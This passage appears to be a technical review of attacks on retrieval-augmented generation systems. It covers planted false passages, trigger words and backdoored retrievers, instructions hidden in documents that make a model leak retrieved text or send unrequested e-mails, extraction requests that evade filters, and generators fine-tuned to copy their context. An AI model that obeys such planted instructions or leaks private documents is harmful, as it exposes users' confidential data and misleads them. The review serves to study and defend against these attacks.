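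The benchmark's results apply only partly to ordinary collections, because GPT-4o mini wrote the added correct texts and each one begins with the target question. This gave them the same ranking advantage as the poisoned texts. A hospital that stores several versions of a guideline would also have more correct documents, but few of them would open with a nurse's exact question, so the repetition would probably protect it less.

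Second, the benchmark did not really test CorruptRAG as a one-document attack. If an attacker plants m documents and the system retrieves r of them among its top five, then

F1 = 2r / (5 + m)

With one planted document, F1 cannot exceed 2/6, or 0.33. The benchmark reports 0.95 for the rewritten version on Natural Questions, which is possible only with five planted documents (m = 5). The results therefore show that CorruptRAG's wording remains persuasive when five copies compete with many correct texts, but not that a single copy would be persuasive.

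Changing how the system searches also weakened the attacks. In multi-turn conversations, the benchmark's system rewrote each question using the earlier turns before searching, so the query no longer matched the wording the attacker had prepared for. Attack success also dropped sharply with FLARE, in which the model first drafts an answer from its own knowledge and searches only if it is unsure. This protects answers to questions the model can already handle but does little for questions about private or recent information, which are the usual reason for adding retrieval.

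### A second ranking step

A retriever embeds the question and each document separately. A reranker processes the question and each document together, and can detect that a copied question does not fit with the rest of the text. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* tested how much this helps, using 500 questions from each of the three usual benchmarks and five poisoned documents per question. The retriever passed 100 candidates to the reranker, which chose five for the generator.

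On Natural Questions, with the small reranker MiniLM and Llama 3 8B as the generator, the template version of CorruptRAG fell from 85.8% to 3.0%, and PoisonedRAG from 72.6% to 34.8%. The table lists these results beside the benchmark's, which have different starting rates because the two studies used different generators and questions.

| Attack on Natural Questions | Zhang, Xin and colleagues: standard | 5 correct texts added | 30 correct texts added | *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*: no reranker | With MiniLM reranker |
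|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, no access to the retriever | 62% | 11% | 3% | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 89% | 14% | 0% | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 88% | 50% | 20% | 85.0% | 27.2% |

The researchers had trained the reranker on 1,000 other examples from the same benchmark. They also appended the target question to every candidate before reranking, which cancels the benefit of copying it. Plain false passages with no copied question lost much less, falling from 37.0% to 27.6%. An operator who installs a ready-made reranker without these steps may not get the same protection.

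The study then adapted the attack by having GPT-4o write new passages in the style that rerankers tend to favour. These passages state the false answer at once, sound like an encyclopedia and stay on the subject. They succeeded for 63.0% of the Natural Questions queries, and the attacker needed no access to the reranker. An attacker with access could also look for small changes in spelling and spacing that raise a passage's score. Changing about five characters per document raised the success rate to 72.2%, close to what PoisonedRAG had achieved without a reranker. With a single document of this kind, the attack succeeded for 58.6% of questions on Natural Questions and 31.6% on MS-MARCO.

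The small edits also worked against a reranker the attacker had not seen. On HotpotQA, documents tuned against MiniLM succeeded for 72.8% of the questions when the system used MiniLM and for 65.8% when it used another model, ELECTRA. An attacker could therefore tune documents on a public reranker and use them against a system with a different one.

The attack still succeeded less often when the retriever passed on more candidates. The version without access to the reranker succeeded for 76.4% of the Natural Questions queries with 40 candidates and 63.0% with 100. Replacing Contriever with BM25, a search method based on matching words, reduced its success rate to 40.8%.

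These rates overstate how many correct answers the attack prevented. Even with no poison, the Natural Questions system with the MiniLM reranker answered only 37.4% of the questions correctly. The attack without access to the reranker lowered that to 15.8%, a loss of about 22 points, while its success rate was 63.0%. Many of the attacker's false answers must therefore have replaced another wrong answer or no answer. That is still harmful if the false answer is more dangerous or more convincing than an admission of ignorance.

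### Newer generators

PaLM 2, which produced PoisonedRAG's best-known figures, is no longer available, and most of the other generators in these studies date from 2024 or earlier. The exceptions are from the first half of 2025. Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG on GPT-4.1 and on GPT-4o mini, with three different models writing the false passages:

| Model that wrote the passages | Success on GPT-4o mini | Success on GPT-4.1 |
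|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 73% | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 84% |

GPT-4.1 was the newer and more capable generator, but it was no harder to mislead. Better models may even help the attacker, since they write more persuasive passages. *ToxicRAG* tested four generators on Natural Questions. The newest, the small Qwen3 4B, gave the false answer most often, for 91% of the questions.

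Zhang, Xin and colleagues also compared ten generators, including models from the Gemini, Llama 4 and DeepSeek families. All were vulnerable, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted much better than the rest, especially when the attack aimed to produce a specific false answer. The researchers conclude that a model can learn to resist false context. The comparison does not show which part of Claude's training was responsible.

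None of these studies tested a generator released in 2026, so their results do not establish whether current models, which reason for longer and can run further searches, would detect the conflict between a planted document and the genuine ones. The table's figures for GPT-4.1 also come from the standard version of Natural Questions, which favours the attacker because it lacks the added correct texts.

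### What the experimenters choose

The basic design is good at establishing cause because only the planted documents change, while the questions, the generator and its instructions stay the same. The false answers are arbitrary, so a system would rarely give them by chance. When a system names the right composer at first, then names John Williams after researchers plant documents about him, the documents are the obvious cause.

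The success rates are harder to apply to a deployed system because the experimenters also choose the questions. They favour questions with one short answer because a program can score them. Zou and colleagues got similar results on FEVER, a benchmark for checking factual claims, where their attack produced the wrong verdict for 97 of 100 claims, but that task also has a fixed set of answers. A nurse who asks how to manage a patient with several conditions needs a longer answer that draws on several documents, and one false passage might distort only part of it.

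The attacker in these experiments also knows in advance what the victim will ask. This is plausible for common questions about a company or a drug, but much less so for the specific questions staff ask an internal assistant.

Every study also starts with the poison already in the knowledge base. The success rate is therefore a conditional probability, and the chance that one attempt misleads a user is

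P(the document enters and stays) × P(a user asks the question while it is there) × ASR

Suppose that one in twenty planted web pages gets past moderators and into the index, and that someone is certain to ask the targeted question. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time once its page is indexed would then work in 4.5% of attempts. That may be enough for an attacker who can cheaply publish hundreds of pages. In a hand-vetted collection, the share of planted pages that reach the index could be close to zero, and these experiments do not measure that share.

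## Documents and retrievers that respond only to a trigger

An attacker who writes a document for one question has to guess that question. With a trigger, the attacker needs only a word or topic that users are likely to mention, such as the name of a company or drug.

To make retrieval depend on a trigger, an attacker can either craft a document that an ordinary retriever returns only for questions containing the trigger, or train the retriever to associate the trigger with the attacker's documents.

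### One document tied to one word

In *Phantom*, Chaudhari and colleagues describe an attacker who gets a single crafted file onto the victim's computer, for example through a spam e-mail. An assistant that searches local files then indexes it. The attacker knows nothing about the other files but, in the main tests, has the parameters of both the retriever and the generator.

Chaudhari and colleagues tested the obvious method, a document that repeats the trigger many times, and it never reached the top five for any of the three triggers they tried. They explain that a well-trained retriever embeds the meaning of the whole question. A question about the price of a games console is about prices as well as the console, so a genuine passage on the subject matches it better than one repeated word.

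They therefore searched for better text. They took n questions without the trigger and made a second copy of each with the trigger t added. With p for the poisoned document, and f and g for the question and document encoders as before, the quantity to minimise is

L = (1/n) Σ [ sim(f(qᵢ), g(p)) − sim(f(qᵢ ⊕ t), g(p)) ]

This is the document's average similarity to the questions without the trigger, minus its average similarity to the same questions with it. If the similarity is a dot product, the formula simplifies to

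L = − g(p) · (1/n) Σ [ f(qᵢ ⊕ t) − f(qᵢ) ]

The sum now contains only the shift that the trigger causes in each question's embedding. The best document therefore points in the direction in which the trigger moves questions on average, whatever their subjects. Chaudhari and colleagues searched for such a document with HotFlip, the token-swapping method that Zou and colleagues also used. The search works better when it can optimise more tokens. For one trigger, the document missed the top five for 82.3% of questions when the optimised text had 32 tokens, but for only 4% when it had 128.

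Some words do not work as triggers. A trigger word must move embeddings far enough that a single document ranks in the top k for questions containing the word but not for other questions. When the researchers tried 198 words from real search questions, only about half produced more than one success. The brand and celebrity names in their main tests may be better triggers than a typical word.

Those tests used MS MARCO, a collection of more than 8 million passages, with Contriever retrieving the top five passages for each question. For each trigger, the researchers drew 25 real questions that already contained it and ran every experiment three times. The poisoned document missed the top five for 0% to 10.7% of the questions, depending on the trigger.

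The attack was weaker on other retrievers. Documents built for DPR missed the top five for 29% to 62% of questions, and documents built for a version of Contriever with extra training on MS MARCO missed it for 7% to 48%. A document built for the original Contriever never reached the top five on DPR or ANCE. However, one document built with MS MARCO questions reached the top five every time on another collection, Natural Questions.

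### What the document makes the generator do

The document contains an instruction for the generator as well as the text for the retriever. It may also include a second optimised string that makes the generator more likely to follow the instruction. When the instruction was to express hatred of the brand or person in the question, four generators with 2 to 8 billion parameters did so for 80% to 96% of questions, and for none without the attack.

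When the instruction was to refuse, the same generators refused 67% to 100% of questions. These figures overstate the effect, because the generators already refused 7% to 57% of questions without any attack. One generator refused 93.3% of questions, although the poisoned document had reached the top five for only 90.7%. Larger models resisted better. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 51% to 68% of questions, and GPT-4 refused 11% to 25%. The attacker had no access to these two models' parameters and could not optimise the second string for them.

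To test for leaks, the researchers planted an instruction to output all the text retrieved for the question. They compared the output with that text by edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one into the other), by the distance between the two texts' embeddings, and by the longest run of characters copied exactly. The Vicuna models leaked most and often reproduced long stretches unaltered, while Llama 3 and Gemma leaked less. These measures show how closely the output resembles the retrieved text on average, but not the share of documents that leaked, so they cannot be compared with the extraction rates in studies of poisoned generators.

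Chaudhari and colleagues also tested whether the text could reach an outsider by giving Llama 3 8B access to an e-mail function. The planted document instructed the model to send the retrieved text to the attacker. Although no user had asked for an e-mail, the model called the function correctly in 41 of 75 attempts (54.7%) with a plain instruction and in 48 of 75 (64.0%) with the optimised string added. All the attempts used a single trigger, and the optimised string's benefit is based on a difference of only seven attempts. The result for the plain instruction is more worrying, because writing such an instruction takes no technical skill. The test did not measure how much private text each e-mail contained.

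### Enron e-mails in ChatRTX

Chaudhari and colleagues also attacked a real product, NVIDIA's ChatRTX, which runs RAG on a personal computer and answers from the owner's files. They installed it with its default settings, under which it retrieves four passages per question, and used a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters as the generator. NVIDIA does not disclose which retriever ChatRTX uses, so they designed their document using Contriever and hoped it would also work on the product's retriever.

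The researchers filled the knowledge base with about 50,000 e-mails from Enron, the collapsed energy company whose internal mail is now a public research dataset. They then added one file containing the poisoned document, with a common financial word as the trigger. When a question contained that word, ChatRTX retrieved the file and output everything it had fetched, including other people's e-mails. A question on a similar subject without the trigger did not retrieve the file. The researchers reported the attack to NVIDIA.

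This shows that the attack can work on a shipped product, but not how often, because Chaudhari and colleagues present individual examples and no success rate. It is unclear why the document transferred to ChatRTX when similar ones failed on DPR and ANCE. NVIDIA's retriever may resemble Contriever, or the document may have had fewer relevant texts to outrank among 50,000 e-mails than it would among 8 million web passages.

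The leak also stayed on the computer that held the e-mails. A person running ChatRTX on their own files would see text they could already open. The danger is greater in an assistant that can send messages or search files its users aren't allowed to read. The researchers tested the e-mail function only in the laboratory, not in ChatRTX.

### A whole topic as the trigger

*BadRAG* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) extended the trigger from one word to a topic, such as a political party, that users can mention in many different words. The attacker needs the retriever's parameters but no information about the generator.

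Xue and colleagues build a passage by minimising the contrastive loss, the formula normally used to train retrievers, but they change the passage instead of the encoders. In this loss, s⁺ is the passage's similarity to a question with the trigger, and the s⁻ terms are its similarities to questions without it. A single passage often cannot match every word associated with a topic, because the words move the questions' embeddings in different directions. They therefore start with one passage per word and merge similar passages.

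The retriever returned at least one of the ten poisoned passages for 98.2% of questions on the topic. One version of the attack raised GPT-4's refusal rate on targeted questions from 0.01% to 74.6%, and another raised its rate of negative answers from 0.22% to 72%.

According to the paper's abstract, the ten passages make up 0.04% of the knowledge base, which implies a collection of about 25,000 passages. MS MARCO is some 350 times larger, so the same ten passages would make up about 0.0001% of it. The percentage therefore reflects the size of the test collection more than the attacker's effort.

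GPT-4 refused far more often in BadRAG's tests than in *Phantom*, where the highest figure was 25%. One likely reason is that Phantom's document simply ordered a refusal, while BadRAG's passages exploit the model's safety training. The two studies also used different questions and documents, so they are only roughly comparable. To produce negative answers, BadRAG uses passages of one-sided facts, which a filter that looks for instructions would probably miss.

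The main advantage of a trigger is that it covers questions the attacker never thought of. Xue and colleagues overstate a different advantage when they argue that a document aimed at one exact question fails once a user rewords it. Xian and colleagues found that such documents usually still worked when GPT-4 reworded the question.

### How training connects a trigger to a document

An attacker who can influence the retriever's training can use text that looks normal. If the same unusual feature often appears in both halves of the training pairs, the encoders can reduce the contrastive loss by giving weight to that feature, even though it is unrelated to the subject.

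A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose training creates a direction in the embedding space that represents the trigger and lies at right angles to everything about the subject. The trigger adds a component a in that direction to the question, and a matching mark adds a component b to the attacker's document. Their dot product is then

f(q) · g(d) = (similarity of subject) + ab

If a and b are both 0.9, an irrelevant advertisement with a subject similarity of 0.10 scores 0.10 + (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.91 and outranks a genuine passage at 0.80. Without the trigger, a is zero, so the advertisement scores only 0.10 and ranks below the genuine passage, which still scores 0.80. A test of search quality on ordinary questions would therefore not detect the manipulation.

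Long and colleagues used grammatical mistakes to create such a link. In 20% of the training pairs, they inserted mistakes into both the question and the passage that correctly answered it. The pairs were still correctly matched, so someone checking for false matches would have found none. The researchers trained DPR on this data and then inserted mistakes into 10,000 passages in a collection of 21 million, or 0.048%.

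At least one of these passages reached the top five for 8.8% to 52.2% of questions that contained mistakes, depending on the benchmark, and for 0.3% to 1.5% of correctly written questions. Many people make grammatical mistakes, so users would set off this backdoor without any further action by the attacker. But the attacker has to plant 10,000 passages, which is a lot even if they make up a small share of the collection.

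The results also depended heavily on the negatives, the passages in the contrastive loss that do not answer the question. Long and colleagues varied them on WebQuestions, a benchmark of short factual questions:

| Negatives used in training | Planted passage in the top five, faulty questions | Same, correct questions |
|---|---|---|
| Passages from other training pairs | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| A mixture of both kinds | 10.3% | 0.3% |
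| The same mixture, with faulty passages removed from the negatives | 50.1% | 7.2% |
| Clean passages that share keywords with the question | 59.9% | 14.5% |

Mistakes are a reliable clue to the right passage only if all the negatives are clean. When some negatives also contain mistakes, the retriever learns only a weak link between mistakes and the right passage. The table supports this explanation, since removing the faulty negatives raised the success rate almost fivefold. An attacker who only supplies data cannot control how the negatives are chosen, and the victim may choose keyword-based ones because they usually improve a retriever.

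An unpoisoned retriever might sometimes return faulty passages by chance when given faulty questions, but the main experiments do not test this. The 3.5% in the table suggests that such matches are rare, at least on WebQuestions. Long and colleagues did not connect the retriever to a generator, so their results cover only retrieval.

### False answers and insecure code

In *TrojanRAG*, Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested complete systems. Their attacker trains a retriever, adds poisoned passages to a knowledge base and publishes the two together as a ready-made way to update a language model. Some triggers are rare strings of letters that the attacker types, and others are ordinary phrases that users may type without knowing their effect.

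In training, the attacker pairs each triggered question with a passage that a language model has written to support a chosen false answer. These pairs are false matches, unlike those in Long and colleagues' attack. Many questions of the same kind share one target to make the link easier to learn. All "who" questions, for example, lead to the same name. Cheng and colleagues train several such links at once and try to keep them from interfering with one another.

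They tested four generators of about 7 billion parameters on four benchmarks of factual questions. The systems gave exactly the attacker's answer to 64–90% of questions when the triggers were rare strings, and to 61–90% when they were ordinary phrases. With an unpoisoned retriever, the rate was 10% or less except for ChatGLM on Natural Questions, where it was 57%. ChatGLM's 83.5% rate on that benchmark with the poisoned retriever therefore overstates the attack's effect.

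The retrieved passages could also weaken a model's safety training. When the researchers put harmful requests to five models directly, less than 10% of the output was harmful. When they added the attacker's triggers and passages, GPT-4 judged 29% to 92% of the output harmful, depending on the model.

In software development, a wrong answer can be insecure code. In *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied assistants that fetch code examples before writing a program. Their attacker publishes a retriever that links a common word in programmers' requests to a particular variable name in the code. To create the link, the attacker takes training pairs whose request contains the word and gives one variable in the matching code that name.

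The attack renames the variable that changes the code's embedding most, which makes it harder for the retriever to match the code by its ordinary meaning. In one test, this choice put a planted sample in the top five for 50.0% of requests, compared with 16.5% when the researchers renamed a variable close in meaning to the new name.

Li and colleagues planted ten insecure samples in a knowledge base of about 22,000. At least one appeared in the top five results for 37% to 51% of the requests that contained the chosen word. Reading the knowledge base beforehand did not reliably help the attacker. The paper's text attributes the highest figure, 51.3%, to an attacker who could read the knowledge base, but its results table lists that figure under an attacker who could not.

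A language model acting as judge found vulnerabilities in 29% to 41% of the code that GPT-4o then wrote and in 24% to 42% of the code from DeepSeek-R1. Without an attack, the rates were 17.6% and 7.6%. The planted samples cannot account for all of this increase. Two older attacks, tested for comparison, rarely got a sample retrieved, yet DeepSeek-R1's rate still rose to between 18% and 28%.

In the clearest case, an older attack placed a sample among the ten that reached the generator for fewer than 1% of requests, yet the judge found vulnerabilities in 22% of DeepSeek-R1's code. With the new attack, tested on the same word, the figure was 32%. That is about 10 percentage points higher than with the older attack, but apparently 25 points higher than with no attack. Some other difference between the runs, perhaps in the requests or in how the retrievers were trained, probably explains the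 remaining gap of about 15 points.

On 100 programs that human reviewers had checked, the judge correctly identified 71% of the vulnerable ones and 77% of the safe ones.

### A poisoned retriever and untouched documents

All the attacks above need at least one planted document. In Xu and colleagues' September 2026 study of search agents, the attacker plants no documents and supplies only the retriever. The researchers fine-tuned each retriever on 27,500 clean examples and about 2,750 poisoned ones (9.1% of the total). Because the attacker trains the retriever, they can choose this share and don't need to hide the poisoned examples from a victim.

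In the tested system, the retriever receives the user's original question along with each new query the search agent writes, so the trigger is present in every round even if the agent's query omits it. To deprive the agent of evidence, the attacker trains the retriever to favour passages that an unpoisoned retriever would rank near the bottom.

The researchers scored answers with F1, which here measures word overlap between an answer and the correct one. On two question-answering benchmarks, the trigger lowered F1 by 18.8 to 30.9 points. On questions without the trigger, the backdoored retrievers stayed within 2 points of the originals.

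Adding an odd word to a question might by itself confuse an agent. To check, Xu and colleagues also tested 90 unmodified questions that already contained the trigger, an ordinary English word. F1 was still 13.9 to 34.7 points lower than with the original retrievers on the same questions.

In another version, the retriever had to keep returning one document from the existing collection, an article about a cathedral in Italy. For 99.8% to 100% of triggered questions, the article appeared among the top three results in every round of the search. Answers got worse, and although the agent searched for about one round longer, this did not restore their quality. A third version was designed to prolong the search. At its strongest setting, it raised the number of rounds by 78% to 88% and the time per question by 80% to 126%, which would increase the operator's costs. Xu and colleagues also report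 that an attacker can make such backdoors harder for standard detectors to find.

### Which of these attacks leak documents

Of the results in this section, only those from *Phantom* show a system disclosing the documents it retrieved.

| Study | What the attacker supplies | What the results show |
|---|---|---|
| Chaudhari and colleagues | One document | Changed answers, leaked text and unrequested e-mail calls |
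| Xue and colleagues | Ten documents | Changed answers |
| Long and colleagues | Training pairs and 10,000 documents | Changed retrieval only |
| Cheng and colleagues | A retriever and documents | Changed answers |
| Li and colleagues | A retriever and ten code samples | Changed retrieval and more vulnerable code |
| Xu and colleagues | A retriever alone | Worse answers and longer searches |

In *Phantom*, an instruction in the document caused the leaks, while the trigger determined when the generator would read it. A backdoored retriever might deliver such an instruction more reliably, since the document would not have to rank high enough to be retrieved by a retriever without a backdoor. None of the four studies of backdoored retrievers in the table reports testing this combination.

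An attacker who can query the system directly could use a secret word as the trigger. But that attacker can also ask the system to repeat its documents without using poison or a trigger, so the value of a backdoor depends on how often such requests fail.

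## How much leaks without any poisoning

A user can often extract documents from an unpoisoned RAG system by asking for them. In the hospital, this would expose private data, including discharge letters, if a public chatbot for patients searched the same index as the staff assistant.

Such requests can succeed because the retrieved text is in the prompt and the generator sometimes has to quote it, as when a nurse needs the exact wording of a guideline. Nothing in the prompt reliably distinguishes that guideline from a confidential letter retrieved with it. The operator can add a rule against quoting confidential text, but the rule is only more text in the prompt. In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama 3 model a standing instruction not to repeat anything it had retrieved. When they asked it to repeat the retrieved text anyway, the overlap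 between its output and that text (ROUGE-L) was 91.1, compared with 91.3 without the instruction.

An attacker's request usually combines a mention of a subject, which determines what the retriever fetches, with an instruction to the generator to repeat what it has been given. The attacker gets nothing if either part fails.

### Early measurements

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, built one system on 500,000 Enron e-mails and another on 200,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Each question retrieved two documents. The attacker could only send questions and read the answers.

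In one test, the attacker sought any text at all and began each of 250 requests with random text from the web. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the generator, these requests retrieved 452 different e-mails and produced 208 different near-copies (ROUGE-L above 0.5). In another test, the attacker used the same generator but sought specific information. 250 requests about particular diseases yielded 148 matching medical conversations, and 250 requests for contact details yielded 205 items of personal information from the e-mails.

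The retriever embeds the whole request, so the wording of the second part, the demand to copy, affects retrieval as well as copying. Zeng and colleagues found that requests with a very short demand retrieved varied documents but rarely made the generator copy them. Requests with a long demand retrieved fewer different documents, probably because the demand made up most of each request and so made them all similar.

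Qi, Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on 1,165 Wikipedia articles created after 1 November 2023. The models had probably not seen these articles in training, so any copied text must have come from the prompt. The overlap between the models' output and the retrieved text ranged from 46 for SOLAR (10.7 billion parameters) to 99 for Qwen1.5 (72 billion). In the Llama 2 family, the overlap rose with model size, from 80 at 7 billion parameters to 90 at 70 billion.

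They also compared four models before and after instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to carry out requests. Tuning raised the overlap by an average of 66 points, which means it makes a model much more likely to reproduce its documents when asked.

In March 2024, Qi, Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that anyone can build by adding instructions and files. They picked 25 from fields including law, finance and medicine. Their original request got a refusal or an empty answer. A more elaborate one, which asked for the output of the product's own file search, obtained text from all 25. It took one attempt for 17 and two for the other eight. Each request yielded about 750 words on average. An attack counted as successful if it leaked any text from the uploaded files, however little.

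These results are out of date, because developers have since replaced the generators and many operators have added rerankers, filters and other components. Some apparent leaks may also have been invented. *When GPT Spills the Tea* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared custom GPTs' answers about their files with records of the actual files, and found that some GPTs had made up files.

### Six attacks on newer systems

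*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests six published attacks under the same conditions, using 14 generators and four collections that range from 3,633 medical documents to 577,401 Enron e-mails. Each attack consisted of 200 requests, and the retriever returned five documents per request. The main results cover six generators and are averages over three set-ups: a plain system, one with a reranker, and one with both a reranker and a rewriter, a model that turns the user's question into several search queries.

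Two of the attacks, adapted from Zeng and colleagues and from Qi, Zhang and colleagues, use requests that do not depend on earlier answers. In the other four, the attacker uses each answer to choose the next request. For example, an attacker using RAG-Thief tries to continue the text already obtained, while one using Pirates of the RAG explores the collection through keywords.

The researchers measured how often a request made the generator copy, and how varied the retrieved documents were. Let T be the share of requests for which the output reproduces at least one retrieved document (ROUGE-L recall above 0.5). Let V be the number of different documents retrieved, divided by the maximum possible, which is 200 × 5 = 1,000. Leakage L is the number of different documents leaked, divided by the same 1,000. They found that

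L ≈ T × V

In Zeng and colleagues' attack on the Enron e-mails, T was 0.885 and V was 0.874 with Gemini 3 Flash as the generator. Their product is 0.77, and the measured leakage was 0.72. With Qwen3 235B, V was almost the same at 0.871, but T and the leakage were both only 0.005.

The formula works because most generators either refuse or copy nearly everything. T counts a request even if only one of the five documents leaks, so the product would be far too high if generators usually copied only one. There are exceptions, such as DeepSeek-V3 under one attack on a collection of financial texts, where the product is 0.44 but the measured leakage was 0.23.

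For a given attack and collection, V varied much less between generators than T did. The table lists T for three of the attacks on the Enron e-mails.

| Generator | Zeng and colleagues' attack | Pirates of the RAG | RAG-Thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.5% | 100% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.5% | 99.0% | 4.0% |
| o4-mini | 31.7% | 88.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.5% | 58.5% | 98.5% |
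| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% | 12.0% | 97.3% |

No generator resisted every attack. DeepSeek-V3 almost never complied with Zeng and colleagues' request but nearly always complied with RAG-Thief's, while GPT-5.1 did the reverse. Testing only one wording can therefore make a system look much safer than it is.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues confirmed that wording matters by swapping the second part of the request, the demand, between attacks. On a scientific collection with Qwen3 8B, replacing the demand in Zeng and colleagues' attack with RAG-Thief's raised T from 39.5% to 100% and doubled leakage from 18.8% to 37.9%, while V stayed at about 38%. In the attack adapted from Qi, Zhang and colleagues, however, the demand also affected V, which ranged from 18.5% to 48.1%.

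How much leaks also depends on which subjects the attacker asks about. The DGEA attack optimises each request so that its embedding lies far from those of the documents already extracted. It achieved a V of only 5% to 17% in *LeakDojo*. In *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) found that DGEA was the best of six attacks at retrieving varied documents. However, its results dropped sharply when the attacker's embedding model differed from the system's. Such a mismatch may explain the poor results in *LeakDojo*.

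Adding a reranker made little difference to leakage. Zhang, Dong and colleagues report that a rewriter helps the attacker by making retrieval more varied, but their detailed results do not consistently support this. With eight further generators tested on the medical collection, the rewriter lowered V for Zeng and colleagues' attack every time, from 36–41% to 29–31%. Zhang, Dong and colleagues also found that systems whose answers stayed closer to the retrieved documents tended to leak more. Such answers contain fewer invented claims, so a change that makes a system more accurate could also make it leak more.

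### Whether better instruction-following means more leakage

Zhang, Dong and colleagues compared each generator's T with its score on IFEval, a test of how precisely a model follows instructions. The correlation was 0.578 (p = 0.039), so IFEval scores account for about a third of the variation in T.

That is moderate evidence from a small group of models, with striking exceptions. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3 235B have almost the same IFEval score, 86.3 and 85.2, yet Zeng and colleagues' request worked 84.5% of the time on one and 0.5% on the other. Qi, Sahu and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini copied more than two small open models did. They also attribute this to stronger instruction-following, but those models differ in size and training as well.

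The comparison before and after instruction tuning is better evidence of a cause, because the underlying model stays the same. However, it doesn't show what happens when a model that already follows instructions well gets better at it. A more capable model is probably better at carrying out a request to copy its documents, but it may also be better at recognising that it should refuse. Qi, Sahu and colleagues saw a sign of such recognition when they compared four wordings of the request. The least successful wording told the model to ignore its previous instructions, which often set off its safety training.

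### Leakage per question and coverage

A high leakage rate per question does not mean that the attacker obtains most of the knowledge base. If N requests each retrieve k documents from a knowledge base of |D| documents, then

coverage = different documents leaked / |D| ≤ kN / |D|

With Gemini 3 Flash and Pirates of the RAG, L was 88.3% on the Enron e-mails and 50.1% on the medical collection, or about 883 e-mails and 501 medical documents out of a possible 1,000 in each case. The attack leaked more per request on the Enron e-mails, but it reached only 0.15% of that collection, compared with 13.8% of the medical one.

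The custom GPTs showed the same pattern. With 100 questions, Qi, Zhang and colleagues recovered 41.7% of a 77,000-word Harry Potter novel, but only 3.2% of a 1,569,000-word Wikipedia collection. They still recovered more text from Wikipedia, about 50,000 words compared with 32,000 from the novel. The model may also have memorized parts of the novel during training, which would inflate the 41.7% figure.

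More requests raise coverage, with diminishing returns. In a longer run of Pirates of the RAG, apparently on the medical collection, coverage was 30.4% after 500 requests, 47.0% after 1,000 and 83.7% after 6,000. The last 1,000 requests added only 1.5 percentage points. Coverage also depends heavily on the choice of attack. In *Connect the Dots*, a 2026 study, 1,000 requests exposed an average of 66.8% of the collection with the study's own attack, which maps the knowledge base as it goes, and 9.6% with RAG-Thief.

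Wang, Qu and colleagues showed in *Silent Leaks* (2026) that ordinary-looking questions can also recover much of a knowledge base without ever asking for a copy. *SNAPRAG* (2026) therefore reports an extraction rate for reproduced text and a separate coverage rate, which counts the documents that useful requests reach, including those the answers only paraphrase.

Coverage matters most when the whole knowledge base is valuable, as with a publisher's archive. Someone looking for one patient's discharge letter needs only one successful request, provided it retrieves the right letter.

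### What a backdoor could add

A backdoor in the generator can raise T but not V, because the retriever still chooses the documents. Suppose V is 0.5. If T is already 0.95 with plain requests, a perfect backdoor would raise leakage only from 0.475 to 0.5. If T is 0.05, it would raise leakage from 0.025 to 0.5, a twentyfold increase.

A backdoor therefore helps most with generators that ignore requests to copy. The results in *LeakDojo* suggest that few generators ignore every wording of such a request, so an attacker who can try several wordings may not need a backdoor. A backdoor's reliability matters more if the operator blocks users after a few suspicious attempts, or if fine-tuning has made the generator less responsive to these requests. Peng and colleagues checked for this effect of fine-tuning by repeating the plain attacks on fine-tuned models.

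A backdoor can also be harder to notice. On the financial collection with DeepSeek-V3, a filter for malicious intent cut the leakage from all six attacks to 2% or less. Zhang, Dong and colleagues got past it without a backdoor by disguising the demand as a routine task, with leakage of up to 59.6%. But a disguised demand must still include an instruction for what to do with the documents, which a better filter might detect. A question with a backdoor's trigger needs no such instruction. An operator could test the generator with every known extraction request, see it refuse them all, and still not find the backdoor.

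## Experiments with generators trained to leak documents

Peng and colleagues designed their backdoor for generators that do not copy documents in response to ordinary requests. Three published requests of this kind almost never worked on Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and fine-tuning also made some other models less responsive to them.

### How the poisoned examples work

An ordinary fine-tuning example for a RAG system consists of a context c (one or more documents), a question q and an answer a. The model reads c and q, and training makes it more likely to produce a. In a poisoned example, the attacker adds the trigger t to the question and replaces the answer with the context itself, or with a reworded version c′:

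ordinary example: (c, q) → a

verbatim extraction: (c, q ⊕ t) → c

paraphrased extraction: (c, q ⊕ t) → c′

The inputs otherwise look the same, so only the trigger tells the model which kind of output to give. For the verbatim attack, fine-tuning minimises

L = − Σ log P(a | c, q) − Σ log P(c | c, q ⊕ t)

where the first sum runs over the ordinary examples and the second over the poisoned ones. The second sum suggests why the backdoor works on documents the attacker has never seen. Each poisoned example has a different context, so memorising a single output would not reduce the loss on all of them. Copying from the prompt would, and language models can already do that. The trigger therefore becomes linked to an operation, copying, and not to any particular text.

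For paraphrased extraction, the attacker needs training outputs that keep the documents' facts but word them differently. In the first version of the study, Peng and colleagues used MedSpaCy, a program for processing medical text, to pick out each document's key terms, then had GPT-4 rewrite the document around them. They wanted to leak the content without long copied passages that a filter could recognise.

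Fine-tuning took Peng and colleagues about 4 to 6 hours on four data-centre graphics processors for their smaller datasets and 223 hours for the largest. An operator who unknowingly fine-tuned a model on a poisoned dataset would pay for this computing time, so the attack would cost the attacker little.

### Results at 5% poison

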